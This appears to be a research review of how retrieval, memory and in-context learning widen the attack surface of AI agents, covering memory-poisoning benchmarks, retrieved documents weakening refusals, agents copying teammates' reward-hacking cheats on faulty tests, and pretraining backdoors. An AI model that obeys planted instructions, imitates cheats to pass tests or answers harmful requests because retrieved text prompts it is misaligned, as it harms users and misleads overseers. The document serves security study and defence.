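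Planted false facts can be very effective too. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) used documents, web pages and code repositories to make assistants save invented facts about their users, and succeeded with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini models. The success rate for saving a false memory reached 99.8% on GPT-5.5 and 95% on the open model Kimi-K2.6. Once an assistant had saved one, it took the action the attacker intended in 60% to 89% of evaluations, depending on the model. The 99.8% is a maximum, not an average, but it comes from a fairly recent model, whereas the best results for bad examples come from GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

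### One model in two agents

These studies differ in so many ways that their success rates are hard to compare, but three benchmarks from 2026 hold more of the conditions constant. In June, Dash and colleagues published a benchmark with 3,240 attacks, in six classes, on two open-source personal assistants, OpenClaw and Hermes. Both agents ran on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, so any difference between them came from the software around the model. For each class, the table shows how often the agent saved the planted content and, when it did, how often it later acted on that content.

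| Planted text | OpenClaw: saved | OpenClaw: then acted on | Hermes: saved | Hermes: then acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | 18% | 44% | 43% | 86% |
| Command with a condition attached | 68% | 14% | 76% | 93% |
| Claim repeated so that a summary includes it | 45% | 11% | 85% | 70% |
| False fact | 8% | 6% | 65% | 42% |
| Invented past success | 32% | 12% | 73% | 35% |
| Harmful step in a reusable procedure | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58% | 62% |

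OpenClaw and Hermes both saved bad examples, in the form of invented past successes, more readily than explicit commands, but were less likely to act on them afterwards. Multiplying the rates of saving and acting gives an overall success rate of about 4% for bad examples in OpenClaw and 26% in Hermes, compared with 8% and 37% for explicit commands. The agents may have acted on bad examples less often because the model treats an old case as one option among several, while a saved command leaves it less choice.

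The same multiplication, averaged over all the classes, gives about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes. Dash and colleagues attribute the gap to how actively each agent uses its memory. Hermes saves information more freely than OpenClaw and loads its memory at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw searches its memory only when it decides to. Because the agents differ in both how they save and how they retrieve information, the test can't show which difference matters more.

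Dash and colleagues trace the attacks to nine vulnerabilities. Two are in the model, which can't reliably separate instructions from data or track where a statement came from. Two are in the prompts, where the rules about what to save are vague and the instructions for summarizing don't take the source of the text into account. The other five are in the software. It doesn't check records before saving them, and it mixes text from every source in one context. Outside text can affect when the software condenses the history. The software also saves new procedures without inspecting them, and it may keep refining a procedure that contains a harmful step.

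For email, Slack and web browsing, the researchers gave the agent the planted text in a block labelled untrusted, whereas a working agent would fetch it with a tool. This simplification could affect the benchmark's rates.

### One agent with five models

*After the Attacker Leaves* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) varied the model instead. Its benchmark, from October, used Nanobot, a small open-source assistant with two places where planted text can persist. One is a memory file that the software adds to the system prompt in every session. The other is a list of scheduled tasks, which starts the agent every 30 minutes even if the user is asleep. The researchers planted an instruction once, then checked whether the agent acted on it in five later rounds. They made 36 attacks through the memory file and 30 through scheduled tasks.

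| Model | Saved to the memory file | Later acted on it | Saved as a scheduled task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 8.3% | 8.3% | 3.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.2% | 22.2% | 10.0% |
| GLM-5 | 25.0% | 11.1% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.2% | 38.9% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 66.7% | 52.8% | 93.3% |

The percentages in the first three results columns are shares of all attacks. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted best, by refusing to save the instruction. They later acted on every instruction they did save, though for GPT-5.4's memory file this happened in only three attacks. GLM-5 often stopped later in the process, because it asked the user for confirmation before sending anything to an unfamiliar address.

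Nanobot's design probably contributes to this obedience. Its system prompt tells the model to apply saved preferences automatically, without asking for confirmation. Once the agent has written an attacker's instruction into the file, the software presents that instruction to the model as one of the user's preferences.

The planted instructions didn't steadily lose effect over the five rounds. This is less surprising given that the memory file didn't change and each round started a new session with the same request. The request always concerned the subject of the planted instruction, so Xu and colleagues regard their memory results as an upper bound. Scheduled tasks don't need a matching request, and the agents carried out nearly all the ones they had saved.

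When Xu and colleagues repeated the memory attacks on Hermes, the success rate fell from 52.8% to 27.8% for Qwen3 and from 22.2% to 5.6% for Claude. They think the wider choice of tools in Hermes led the better-trained models to recognise the planted text as untrustworthy. The built-in defences of Hermes don't explain the improvement, since its scanner for suspicious memory content matched none of the 89 files of planted text. These results need not conflict with those of Dash and colleagues, who found Hermes highly exposed when they compared it with OpenClaw, using a different model and different attacks.

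GPT-5.4 saved few planted instructions here, while GPT-5.5 saved up to 99.8% of the false facts in *Hidden in Memory*. The setups differ too much for a firm comparison, but a plausible explanation is that developers trained their models to distrust commands in outside text more than claims about the user.

### Five memory systems

In *MemoryDojo* (November 2026), Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues compared five open-source memory systems. Their agent worked through a series of office, travel, banking or messaging tasks, each in a new session. They planted an instruction in a tool result once, in the first session, so it could affect later tasks only through memory. The results below are for GPT-5.6-Luna. For the last column, another model first refined the planted text for each memory system.

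| Memory system | What it stores | Runs in which it saved the text | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks affected | Later tasks affected, refined text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes | 99% | 90% | 21% | 44% |
| Memora | Facts linked to full episodes | 98% | 86% | 20% | 30% |
| Letta | Core memory plus an archive | 99% | 65% | 15% | 46% |
| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 61% | 57% | 8% | 21% |
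| Graphiti | A graph of relations | 98% | 33% | 8% | 9% |

None of the systems was immune. Graphiti resisted best, although it saved the planted text almost every time. In one run the researchers inspected, its store contained the exact text, but the search missed it because it returned only facts about relations. Mem0 often dropped the instruction when it extracted facts from each session before saving them. On three other models, the order of the systems changed somewhat, but Graphiti always had the lowest rate, and A-MEM and Memora stayed high.

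The planted text also spread in all five systems. When the agent acted on it and then saved an account of the session, the agent added a new copy to memory. With A-MEM, at least one such copy turned up in 40% of the later tasks that retrieved planted text, and refining the text raised this to 63%. The researchers suggest that several agreeing records can make a malicious instruction look like an established requirement.

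A long genuine history weakened the attack. In another test, which used tasks from all four areas and a memory that already held about 50 sessions of harmless conversation, the share of later tasks affected fell to 5.3% with Memora, 4.7% with A-MEM and zero with Letta, which had done worst with refined text. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues think existing memories may have kept the planted text out of Letta's core memory, the part that is always in the context. The low rates can be misleading because one harmful action may be enough to do damage, and 45% of runs with Memora still included at least one.

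These results only partly support the idea that more active memory means more exposure. A large memory can protect an agent, because genuine records compete with the planted ones for retrieval. Dong and colleagues saw the same effect in one of their three tests. Agents seem more exposed when they save outside text freely, keep it close to its original form and put it back into the context without being asked. Those habits are also useful. In the test with a long history, A-MEM and Memora also answered questions about old conversations most accurately, getting 77% and 75% right, compared with 64% to 70% for the other three.

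*MemoryDojo* and *After the Attacker Leaves* both planted instructions. Of the three benchmarks, only the one by Dash and colleagues directly tested invented successes, and it used a single model weaker than the best of late 2026. It is therefore still unclear how readily the newest models would imitate a bad example from memory.

### Cases outside the laboratory

Companies have already tried to plant text in the memories of assistants that people use every day. Microsoft (2026) examined AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct attempts by 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. The companies put buttons on their websites, or links in emails, that offered to summarise a page with AI. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prefilled request that also told it to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it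 in future.

Every case involved a real business that wanted publicity, including one that sold security products. Free tools had made the technique about as easy as installing a website plugin. This could do more harm than an ordinary advertisement, because someone who asks for investment or health advice months later won't know that a company has influenced the answer. But Microsoft's examples of people losing money this way are hypothetical.

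Microsoft counted attempts but doesn't report how many changed an assistant's memory or later answers. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. The 50 attempts come from links Microsoft could observe in email, so they can't show how common the practice is across the web.

Security researchers at Radware have demonstrated a more dangerous attack. *ZombieAgent* (2026), which is separate from the similarly named academic study, describes a way to put lasting instructions into an agent's long-term memory without the user clicking anything. Radware warns that the attack could turn the agent into a "silent insider" and spread between organisations. Radware sells security products, and its finding is evidence of what an attacker could do, not of an actual theft.

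Both cases relied on planted instructions. The evidence that agents imitate invented successes still comes from laboratories. This kind of attack would also be harder to notice in practice. Microsoft could search for its cases because the links contained words about remembering and trusting a source, but an invented record of a routine refund could omit such words.

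## Why retrieval can weaken refusals when nothing has been planted

The attacks on retrieval and memory all relied on planted text, but models also refuse less often when they read ordinary documents that nobody has tampered with. In studies of this effect, the user makes a harmful request openly, without a jailbreak, and researchers compare the same model's responses with and without retrieved text.

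### The same models with and without documents

*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested 11 models on 5,592 harmful questions. Each model answered once from its own knowledge and once with five paragraphs that a keyword search had picked from English Wikipedia. An AI judge marked each answer safe or unsafe. Eight of the models gave markedly more unsafe answers with retrieval. Llama-3-8B's share of unsafe answers, for example, rose from 0.3% to 9.2%.

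Only 5.3% of the retrieved sets included a harmful answer to the question, although Wikipedia contains some dangerous facts. The table shows the share of unsafe answers for six of the models, depending on what was in their context.

| Model | No documents | Only safe documents | At least one unsafe document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
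| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |

Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers 7.9% of the time when the retrieved documents were safe and 31.5% of the time when they were unsafe. Because 94.7% of its answers followed safe documents, the overall unsafe rate was about 9.2%, and about 82% of the unsafe answers followed safe documents. In one case, a model turned a document about police tracking vehicles by GPS into advice on escaping pursuit. Models also added harmful details from their training, although the prompt instructed them to use only the documents.

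Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly changed. Gemma-7B seems unaffected by safe documents, but it also declined 22% of harmless questions whose answers were in the documents it was given, so it may just have been bad at using documents.

*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that decide whether to search. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini and four open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. Averaged over the five models, the refusal rate on unsafe prompts from the XSTest benchmark fell from 97% without retrieval to 80% with Wikipedia and 78% with web search. On SafeArena, a set of harmful tasks for web agents, it fell from 84% to 63% with Wikipedia and 61% with web search. Retrieval made no significant difference to the safety of answers to harmless prompts.

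These averages differ little between Wikipedia and the whole web, although the researchers conclude that broader access to information weakens refusals further. Refusal rates fell less in larger models. With access to Wikipedia, the refusal rate on SafeArena fell from 82% to 24% for the smallest Gemma 3 model and from 91% to 70% for the largest.

The agents differed from the plain models in their software and instructions as well as in what they read, so this comparison can't show which difference weakened the refusals.

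### Four possible causes

One possible cause is that the model would have answered the harmful request all along but lacked the knowledge, which the document supplies. Retrieval may also turn the task into summarising, which safety training may not have covered. The extra text might also lead the model to give the harmful request less weight. Finally, simply having tools may make models more likely to act and less likely to refuse.

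These explanations make different predictions. If missing knowledge were the cause, only documents that contain the answer would be dangerous. If length were the cause, random documents would weaken refusals as much as relevant ones. If having tools were enough to weaken refusals, the agent would refuse less often even before it retrieved anything.

### What the document contains

Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, gave models different documents directly, without running a search. They wrote harmful questions that could be answered from particular Wikipedia articles and asked five open models 346 of them. Each model received no document, an article containing the answer, related articles without the answer, or random harmless articles. The table shows how often the reply contained the expected harmful answer.

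| Model | No document | Answer in document | Related documents | Random documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Missing knowledge clearly limits how often models give harmful answers, since every model gave the harmful answer far more often when a document contained it. A company could therefore make its agent less safe just by including an encyclopedia in its knowledge base.

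Three AI judges also assessed whether each reply was unsafe, regardless of whether it contained the expected answer. With related documents, Gemma, Llama and Ministral gave unsafe replies about as often as they did without documents, or less often. Phi's rate rose slightly and Qwen's rose more clearly. In one case, Qwen refused a question about a chemical agent when it had no documents. Given related articles, it replied that they lacked the information, then described what to do anyway.

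Random documents produced the safest replies, partly because the prompts required the models to answer only from the documents. In many refusals, the models merely reported that the information was missing. A model that refuses for this reason may well comply once it retrieves a document that contains the information.

*Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) found a stronger effect from related pages. The study paired 320 harmful requests with 1,405 real web pages and tested eight open models. GPT-4o scored each reply from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The average score was 1.80 without a page, 2.66 when an agent fetched a related page, and 1.72 with an unrelated page.

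Even pages that warned against the harmful behaviour raised the average to 2.25, while pages that directly helped with it raised it to 2.91. Replies to the warning pages often included harmful details that were not on the pages, and masking the topic's keywords restored refusals. The researchers infer that a page about a dangerous subject activates related knowledge the model already has. This seems plausible and would explain Qwen's reply about the chemical agent. But the warning and helpful pages came from different websites and differed in length and other ways, so stance may not be the only cause of the gap between 2.25 and 2.91.

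Related documents had little effect on most of the models that Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested. One possible reason is that their benchmark asks for specific facts and leaves out requests to write harmful content. The other two studies included such requests, for example for a misleading speech or a threatening message, and a model can write those without finding any particular fact. None of the three studies tested this explanation.

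Commercial models seem less affected by related pages. Warning pages raised the scores of GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet by less than 0.1 points, but raised the scores of two Gemini models by 0.39 and 0.61. Retrieved text can also make models refuse more. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) describes models that decline harmless requests because the retrieved documents contain harmful material.

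### Length

The results for random and unrelated documents suggest that added length alone is not enough to weaken refusals. A test by Yu and colleagues points the same way. A single retrieved document caused most of the drop in refusals, and up to four rounds of searching, with ten documents per round, reduced refusals only slightly further.

These contexts were still short compared with what an agent accumulates over a long job. Indira Saravanan and Fraser supplied at most three documents of 12,000 characters each, while an agent may make hundreds of tool calls. Dilution could matter more as the agent's history grows.

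Some evidence for this comes from models that use tools to examine images. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models with and without tools for tasks such as zooming and reading text. With tools, all 11 more often failed to refuse. The average failure rate rose from 14.6% to 16.8% for GPT-5.4, from 20.8% to 25.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 and from 27.1% to 31.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models are much newer than those in the retrieval studies, so the problem has shrunk but still exists.

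Repeating the original request and image just before the final answer reduced the failures by 7.6% on average, as one would expect if the model had been losing track of the request. Failures also became more common as the number of tool calls rose, but this is weaker evidence, because a model that is already going to refuse is unlikely to keep calling tools.

### Tools and the change of task

Takehi and colleagues also gave the models a fake zoom tool that returned the original image unchanged. The failure rate was 34.2% with the fake tool and 34.0% with the real one. Calling a tool therefore seems to affect the failure rate even when the tool returns nothing new.

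A model can refuse less often as an agent even before it calls any tool. In *Tool Specifications Matter*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) sent the same harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B set up as a chatbot and as an agent. The agent's prompt added a role, tool descriptions and instructions for using the tools. The model refused 58% of the requests as a chatbot and 3% as an agent.

To find out which addition was responsible, they measured how well the model's internal activity separated harmful requests from harmless ones. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request gets a higher refusal score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. It was 0.927 for the chatbot and 0.740 for the full agent. A chatbot prompt padded to the agent's length scored 0.916, which is more evidence that length was not the cause. Rewriting the tool descriptions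 from their usual structured format into plain text raised the agent's score to 0.885, while keeping the format but replacing the words with nonsense raised it only to 0.776. The format seems to cue the model to carry out a task. Two other small open models showed a similar pattern.

Nawal and colleagues separated the effect of the tool from the effect of the page it fetched. Pasting a related page into the prompt raised the average score from 1.80 to 2.47, and letting the agent fetch the same page raised it to 2.66. In these eight models, the page accounted for about 0.67 points of the increase and the tool for another 0.19.

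The average was 2.44 when the agent fetched the page for a harmless request and received the harmful request only afterwards. The researchers attribute the difference to a "commitment bias", meaning that a model becomes less likely to refuse a harmful request once it has acted on it. Adding an unrelated harmless exchange beforehand produced only about a third of this improvement, so the extra turn alone doesn't explain it. Five of six commercial models showed the same pattern, but DeepSeek-V3 showed the reverse.

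An agent with an unrelated page was no more harmful than a model without tools, which is surprising if tools by themselves weaken refusals. The different requests in the two studies may also explain this. Pan, Yang and colleagues asked for harmful actions that the tools could carry out, whereas Nawal and colleagues asked for harmful text based on the page, and an unrelated page contained little that the model could use.

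The summarising explanation is the hardest to isolate, because any relevant document gives the model something to summarise. An and colleagues and Yu and colleagues both suggest this explanation but don't test it directly. The unrelated pages came with the same instruction to answer from the content, so the instruction alone can't be enough to weaken refusals. Takehi and colleagues did find a shift in emphasis. When models with tools refused, 52% of their answers began by describing the image. Only 10% began with a safety concern, compared with 26% for models without tools.

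Overall, relevant content is the best-supported cause of unsafe answers to questions. Tools add to the problem, perhaps a great deal when the request is for an action. There is little evidence that context length alone contributes, except possibly in very long tasks.

### The decision to search

An agent can also refuse by never starting the search. *Before Retrieval Begins*, by the same team as *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, gave seven open models 296 harmful requests, each with a web address. Depending on the model, the agent fetched the page for 8% to 90% of the requests. When asked only to summarise the same page, the agent fetched it at least 95% of the time.

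The researchers then replaced parts of the harmful requests with neutral wording. Changing what the user wanted done shifted the fetching rate by 19 percentage points on average, and changing the topic shifted it by 8. This suggests a filter for dangerous topics would miss much of what makes these models hesitate. The rewording also changed how natural and specific some requests were, so the 19 points don't measure the effect of harmful intent alone.

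After fetching a page for a harmful request, the models gave a harmful reply 74.5% of the time on average. This figure doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval, because a model that agrees to fetch the page is probably already inclined to help. A model could also give harmful replies without searching. Mistral-7B fetched a page for only 8% of the harmful requests but gave harmful replies to 67% of all harmful requests, mostly from its own knowledge. A test limited to replies that followed a search would have missed nearly all of these.

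### Imitation between agents

Agents that work in teams read each other's work as well as documents, and they can pick up bad habits from their teammates. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with programming agents. Each problem came with a faulty test that every correct program would fail. The instructions forbade using tricks to pass it, so an honest agent had to accept the failure or report the test.

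When agents built on GPT-5.6-Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, they could read a shared record of their teammates' programs, each labelled "accepted" if it passed the tests and "rejected" if it didn't. Of the agents that saw a cheating program labelled "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

This contrast probably overstates the influence of the example. Teammates worked on the same problem, so an agent that saw a cheat often had a problem where cheating was easy or tempting. Another experiment controlled for this by giving agents prepared records. Among GPT-5.6-Luna agents, 44% cheated when the record contained no accepted cheat and 96% did when it contained one. For GPT-4.1 the two rates were 9% and 86%, and for GPT-5.6-Terra they were 17% and 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it saw an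 accepted cheat.

GPT-5.6-Luna started as high as 44% because the team instructions included one sentence stating that the system accepts programs that pass the visible tests. That sentence had a similar effect on agents working alone with an empty record.

The agents seem to have both taken the "accepted" label as permission and learned from the example how to pass the test. When the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%, so permission matters. But 68% is still high, and in another experiment 34% of agents cheated after seeing a cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected.

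The cheating depended largely on what was in the agent's context. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70% of new problems later in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32% respectively. This fits in-context learning, since the model's weights never changed. One example was enough to change the behaviour of some fairly recent models, whereas the many-shot attacks of 2024 needed far more to override refusals.

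The 94% is not the success rate of an attack, because Vaid wrote the first cheat into the record in most experiments and didn't test whether an outsider could have put it there. The agents also had a strong incentive to cheat because honest work always failed, and cheating to pass a faulty test is much less serious than stealing data. The experiments show how readily some agents imitate a colleague's rule-breaking, but not whether they would imitate a crime.

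### A fair baseline for attack studies

Comparing planted text with no retrieval may overstate the attacker's effect, because ordinary documents would also have caused some of the harm. In An and colleagues' data, unsafe documents raised Llama-3-8B's rate of unsafe answers by 31.2 percentage points compared with no documents, but by only 23.6 points compared with safe ones. About a quarter of the apparent effect would therefore have occurred with safe documents too. This estimate is rough because the questions that retrieved unsafe documents were mostly about malware, and the model may have been more likely to answer those.

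Random documents would also make a poor baseline. In Indira Saravanan and Fraser's tests, models gave fewer harmful answers with random documents than with none, so using them as the baseline would make an attack look stronger than it was. A fairer comparison uses harmless documents on the same subject, in the same number and of similar length, with the same tools and instructions. Vaid's results show how much the instructions matter. With no cheat to copy, GPT-5.6-Luna's cheating rate was either 7% or 44%, depending on the set-up.

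The choice of baseline matters less when the attacker has a very specific goal, as in the PoisonedRAG experiments, where the attacker chose a particular wrong answer that the system would rarely have given by accident. The baseline matters much more when a study counts any unsafe reply or any failure as a successful attack. AgentPoison, for example, apparently counted some of its hospital agent's failures as successful attacks even though the planted records hadn't caused them. An operator who deletes every planted document should expect the agent to refuse only as often as it does with ordinary documents, which may be much less often than its developer measured in plain chat.

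## Whether these techniques widen the attack surface

When ordinary documents weaken an agent's refusals, the agent has a fault, but nobody outside gains a way to steer it. A system's attack surface is the set of points at which an outsider can influence it. The argument that retrieval, memory and in-context learning widen this surface has five premises:

1. An agent's behaviour changes with what is in its context.
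2. People other than the operator can write some of what goes into that context.
3. Changing the behaviour takes little input.
4. The agent acts with its owner's permissions.
5. The effect can outlast the attacker's contact with the agent, or reach other users.

Strictly, the first two premises are enough to show that the attack surface widens. If a stranger's text can reach the context, and the context changes the agent's behaviour, the stranger can influence the agent, however weakly. The third premise concerns how easily an attacker can use that influence, and the last two concern how much damage can result.

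### Behaviour changes with context

The experiments leave little doubt about this premise in general. But a good enough model might use the information in a document and ignore any instructions planted there. Newer models seem better at this. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, took 100 planted instructions from live websites and had 13 models summarise the pages. Small open models followed the planted instruction in 4.2% of runs, and closed commercial models in 0.6%.

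Nearly all of these instructions, though, simply ordered the model to drop its task, so the low rates are weak evidence about carefully written attacks. Models complied in 3.9% of runs when they received plain text and in 1.1% when they received the page's HTML code, which often revealed that the instruction was invisible to human readers. Some of the apparent resistance occurred because the HTML was too long for some models' context windows. In six runs, a model pointed out the planted instruction and followed it anyway.

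Resisting planted instructions also doesn't protect a model from planted false facts. Operators add retrieval so that documents will change the agent's answers, and a shop's agent has to believe the shop's returns policy to be useful. GPT-5.5 saved planted false facts far more readily than GPT-5.4 saved planted instructions, though in a different test. Models' resistance to bad examples may fall somewhere in between, since some recent models copied a teammate's cheat almost every time and Claude Opus 5.5 never did.

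So better models weaken this premise much more for instructions than for facts. Even for instructions, *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes indirect prompt injection as "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on".

### Other people can write to the context

Older software was also exposed to untrusted content. Mail programs accept messages from strangers, browsers open strangers' pages, and people have long manipulated search engines to promote their own sites. One could conclude that an agent reading the same inbox does not widen the attack surface.

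Attackers could already email their victims before agents existed, but those emails did harm by fooling the reader or exploiting a flaw in the mail program. With an agent, ordinary text can also change what a program does. In EchoLeak, an email did this without the victim having to open it. Jiang and colleagues compare the documents an agent reads with the code libraries that conventional software depends on. A developer can list and verify those libraries before release, but an agent picks its documents while it works, so nobody can list them all in advance.

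Attackers can also combine an older technique, manipulating search rankings, with indirect prompt injection. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns, found by the security company Zscaler, in which attackers first manipulated search rankings to make agents more likely to find their pages. One page posed as software documentation to run a payment scam, and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service. Microsoft compares businesses that plant recommendations in assistants' memories to search-engine manipulators and adware makers. It also warns that an assistant told to trust a website may extend that trust to comments strangers leave there.

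Comments seem to be a minor channel so far. Khodayari and colleagues found that website operators had placed 78% of the planted instructions themselves. Another 20% were in material that a site hosts for others, such as job advertisements, and 1.4% were in comments and other user posts. An agent that visited only carefully chosen sites would have avoided most of these instructions, although an attacker who knew which sites it trusted could target those sites.

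### Little input is enough

"Little input" can mean at least four things: few planted items, a small share of the store, little access to the system, or little skill. An attack can be small by one measure and large by another, as the main experiments show.

| Attack | Items planted | Share of the store | Access needed | Skill needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 5 texts per question | 0.0002% | Add texts to the store; know the question | Write convincing false text | Chosen wrong answer to 97% of questions |
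| Zhang and colleagues | 1 text per question | 0.00004% | The same, and know the right answer | Write convincing false text | Chosen wrong answer to 84–98% of questions |
| Chang and colleagues | 1 email per question | One email in a mailbox | Send an email; know the question; know or guess the encoder | Optimise text by computer | Phishing links to every contact in 98% of runs with GPT-4o |
| AgentPoison | 2 to 20 records | 0.04–0.29% | Edit the store; see inside the encoder; add a phrase to others' requests | Optimise text by computer | Final goal in 62.6% of trials |
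| Dong and colleagues | 15 requests | About a fifth or more | Use an agent whose users share a memory | Write suitable requests | 76.8% of victims' requests |
| Many-shot jailbreaking | 256 examples | Not applicable | Submit a whole invented conversation | Assemble examples | Consistent harmful answers from Claude 2.0 |

The shares in the first two rows are for a single question and a store of 2.7 million texts. PoisonedRAG planted 500 texts, about 0.02% of the store, to attack all 100 test questions.

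Every attack in the table required a lot on at least one measure, such as the attacker's access or the share of memory poisoned. AgentPoison needed very few poisoned records, but its attacker needed almost an insider's access. Dong and colleagues' attacker needed hardly any access, but the poisoned records filled a large part of a tiny memory.

The poisoned share of the document store produces the most striking numbers but is the least informative measure, because adding documents on other subjects lowers it without making the attack any harder.

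Skill is the hardest to judge, since one person can package a difficult method for others to use. The companies in Microsoft's study, for example, only had to install a plugin. Their attacks probably ranked lowest on the four measures, since they needed one link and a reader who clicked it, but nobody knows how often they worked. Some attacks need no special method, since plain false statements often worked in the PoisonedRAG experiments.

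The main objection to this premise is that researchers chose favourable conditions, such as a known question or a nearly empty memory. In *MemoryDojo*, a long harmless history made a planted instruction much less effective. However, an attacker can plant more than one text and can predict some questions, such as customers asking about refunds. The premise therefore holds in a limited form, because a few texts can be enough once they are in the store and match what people ask. Getting them into the store may be easy or nearly impossible, depending on the agent.

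### Planting text in training data

A similar result about training data is easy to confuse with these. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 documents planted in pretraining data could give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears when the prompt contains a chosen phrase. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

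Models of every size reliably acquired the backdoor from 250 planted documents, but none did from 100, even though the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.00016% of the training text for the largest models and, at the standard ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, about 0.0035% for the smallest. The full paper, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), describes the same pattern in fine-tuning.

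In both retrieval and pretraining, the number of planted texts matters more than their share of the total, but probably for different reasons. A search returns only the few passages closest to the query. In pretraining, the model trains on all the documents, but the clean ones don't contain the chosen phrase, so they presumably do little to counteract what the model learns about it from the planted ones.

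The backdoor only made the models write gibberish, and it is unclear whether 250 documents would be enough for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Retrieval attacks have already made test agents send phishing emails, with fewer than 250 texts. But a backdoor in the weights would reach everyone who used the model, and no operator could remove it by cleaning a knowledge base.

Anthropic argues that attackers' main difficulty has always been getting text into the training data at all, not the number of documents, since anyone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer. The same applies to retrieval, where an attacker who can add one text to a store can often add five. For both kinds of attack, an attacker's access is therefore a better guide to the danger than the number of documents.

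### The agent acts with its owner's permissions

Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" when someone who lacks its authority tricks it into misusing that authority. Jiang and colleagues apply the idea to agents, which often have broad permissions and long-lived login credentials so that they can finish their tasks. An outsider who can't log in to a shop's email account may be able to get the shop's agent to send a message from it.

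One could object that the fault then lies in the permissions and has little to do with retrieval. The security company Forcepoint found ten texts planted on live websites for purposes that included fraud, destroying data and stealing login keys. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*, Forcepoint researcher Mayur Sewani considers an AI that can only summarise web pages low-risk and expects the impact to grow with the AI's privileges.

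This is mostly right, but EchoLeak took data through an agent that only had to write an answer. Some jobs also require an agent to both read untrusted text and take actions, which is a dangerous combination. In a proof of concept, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute had agents built by Anthropic and OpenAI check untrusted code for security problems. The agents had to read the code to check it, and text planted there led them to run an attacker's commands on the user's computer.

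The institute concludes that nobody should use an agent that reads untrusted data and can run arbitrary code, and that limiting agents' autonomy will not fully solve the problem. A proof of concept is weak support for such a general conclusion, because it shows that an attack is possible but not how often it would succeed. It does show that operators can't always remove the permission and still have the agent do its job.

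Permissions also make ordinary software flaws more serious. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flaw in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, that let another extension in the same browser fake a user's click and make Claude read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. This attack needed a hostile extension but no planted text, so part of an agent's attack surface is unrelated to in-context learning or retrieval.

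### Effects that last or spread

The fifth premise is true of only some agents. An agent without memory loses the planted text when the session ends. If each user has a separate memory, one user's bad records don't reach other users. A long history of genuine records can also keep an agent from retrieving the bad ones.

Until recently there was little systematic evidence about how much such differences matter. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and found no benchmark for attacks that continue across sessions. The three memory benchmarks published since then partly fill this gap. In their tests, the planted text affected between none and more than half of the later tasks, depending on the agent and the model.

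An attack can also last without agent memory, because web pages stay online. Khodayari and colleagues looked up older copies of the pages where they had found planted instructions. Of the pages with a copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained such an instruction. Anyone's agent that visited in the meantime could have read it.

### One model in three deployments

Suppose the online shop uses the same model in three ways: as a chatbot with no retrieval, as a chatbot with a knowledge base that the shop's staff maintain, and as an assistant with web access, memory and email.

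| | No retrieval | Curated knowledge base | Web, memory and email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can write to its context | Staff and the customer in the conversation | Also suppliers whose documents the staff import | Also website owners, people who post comments, anyone who emails the shop, and other customers if they share a memory |
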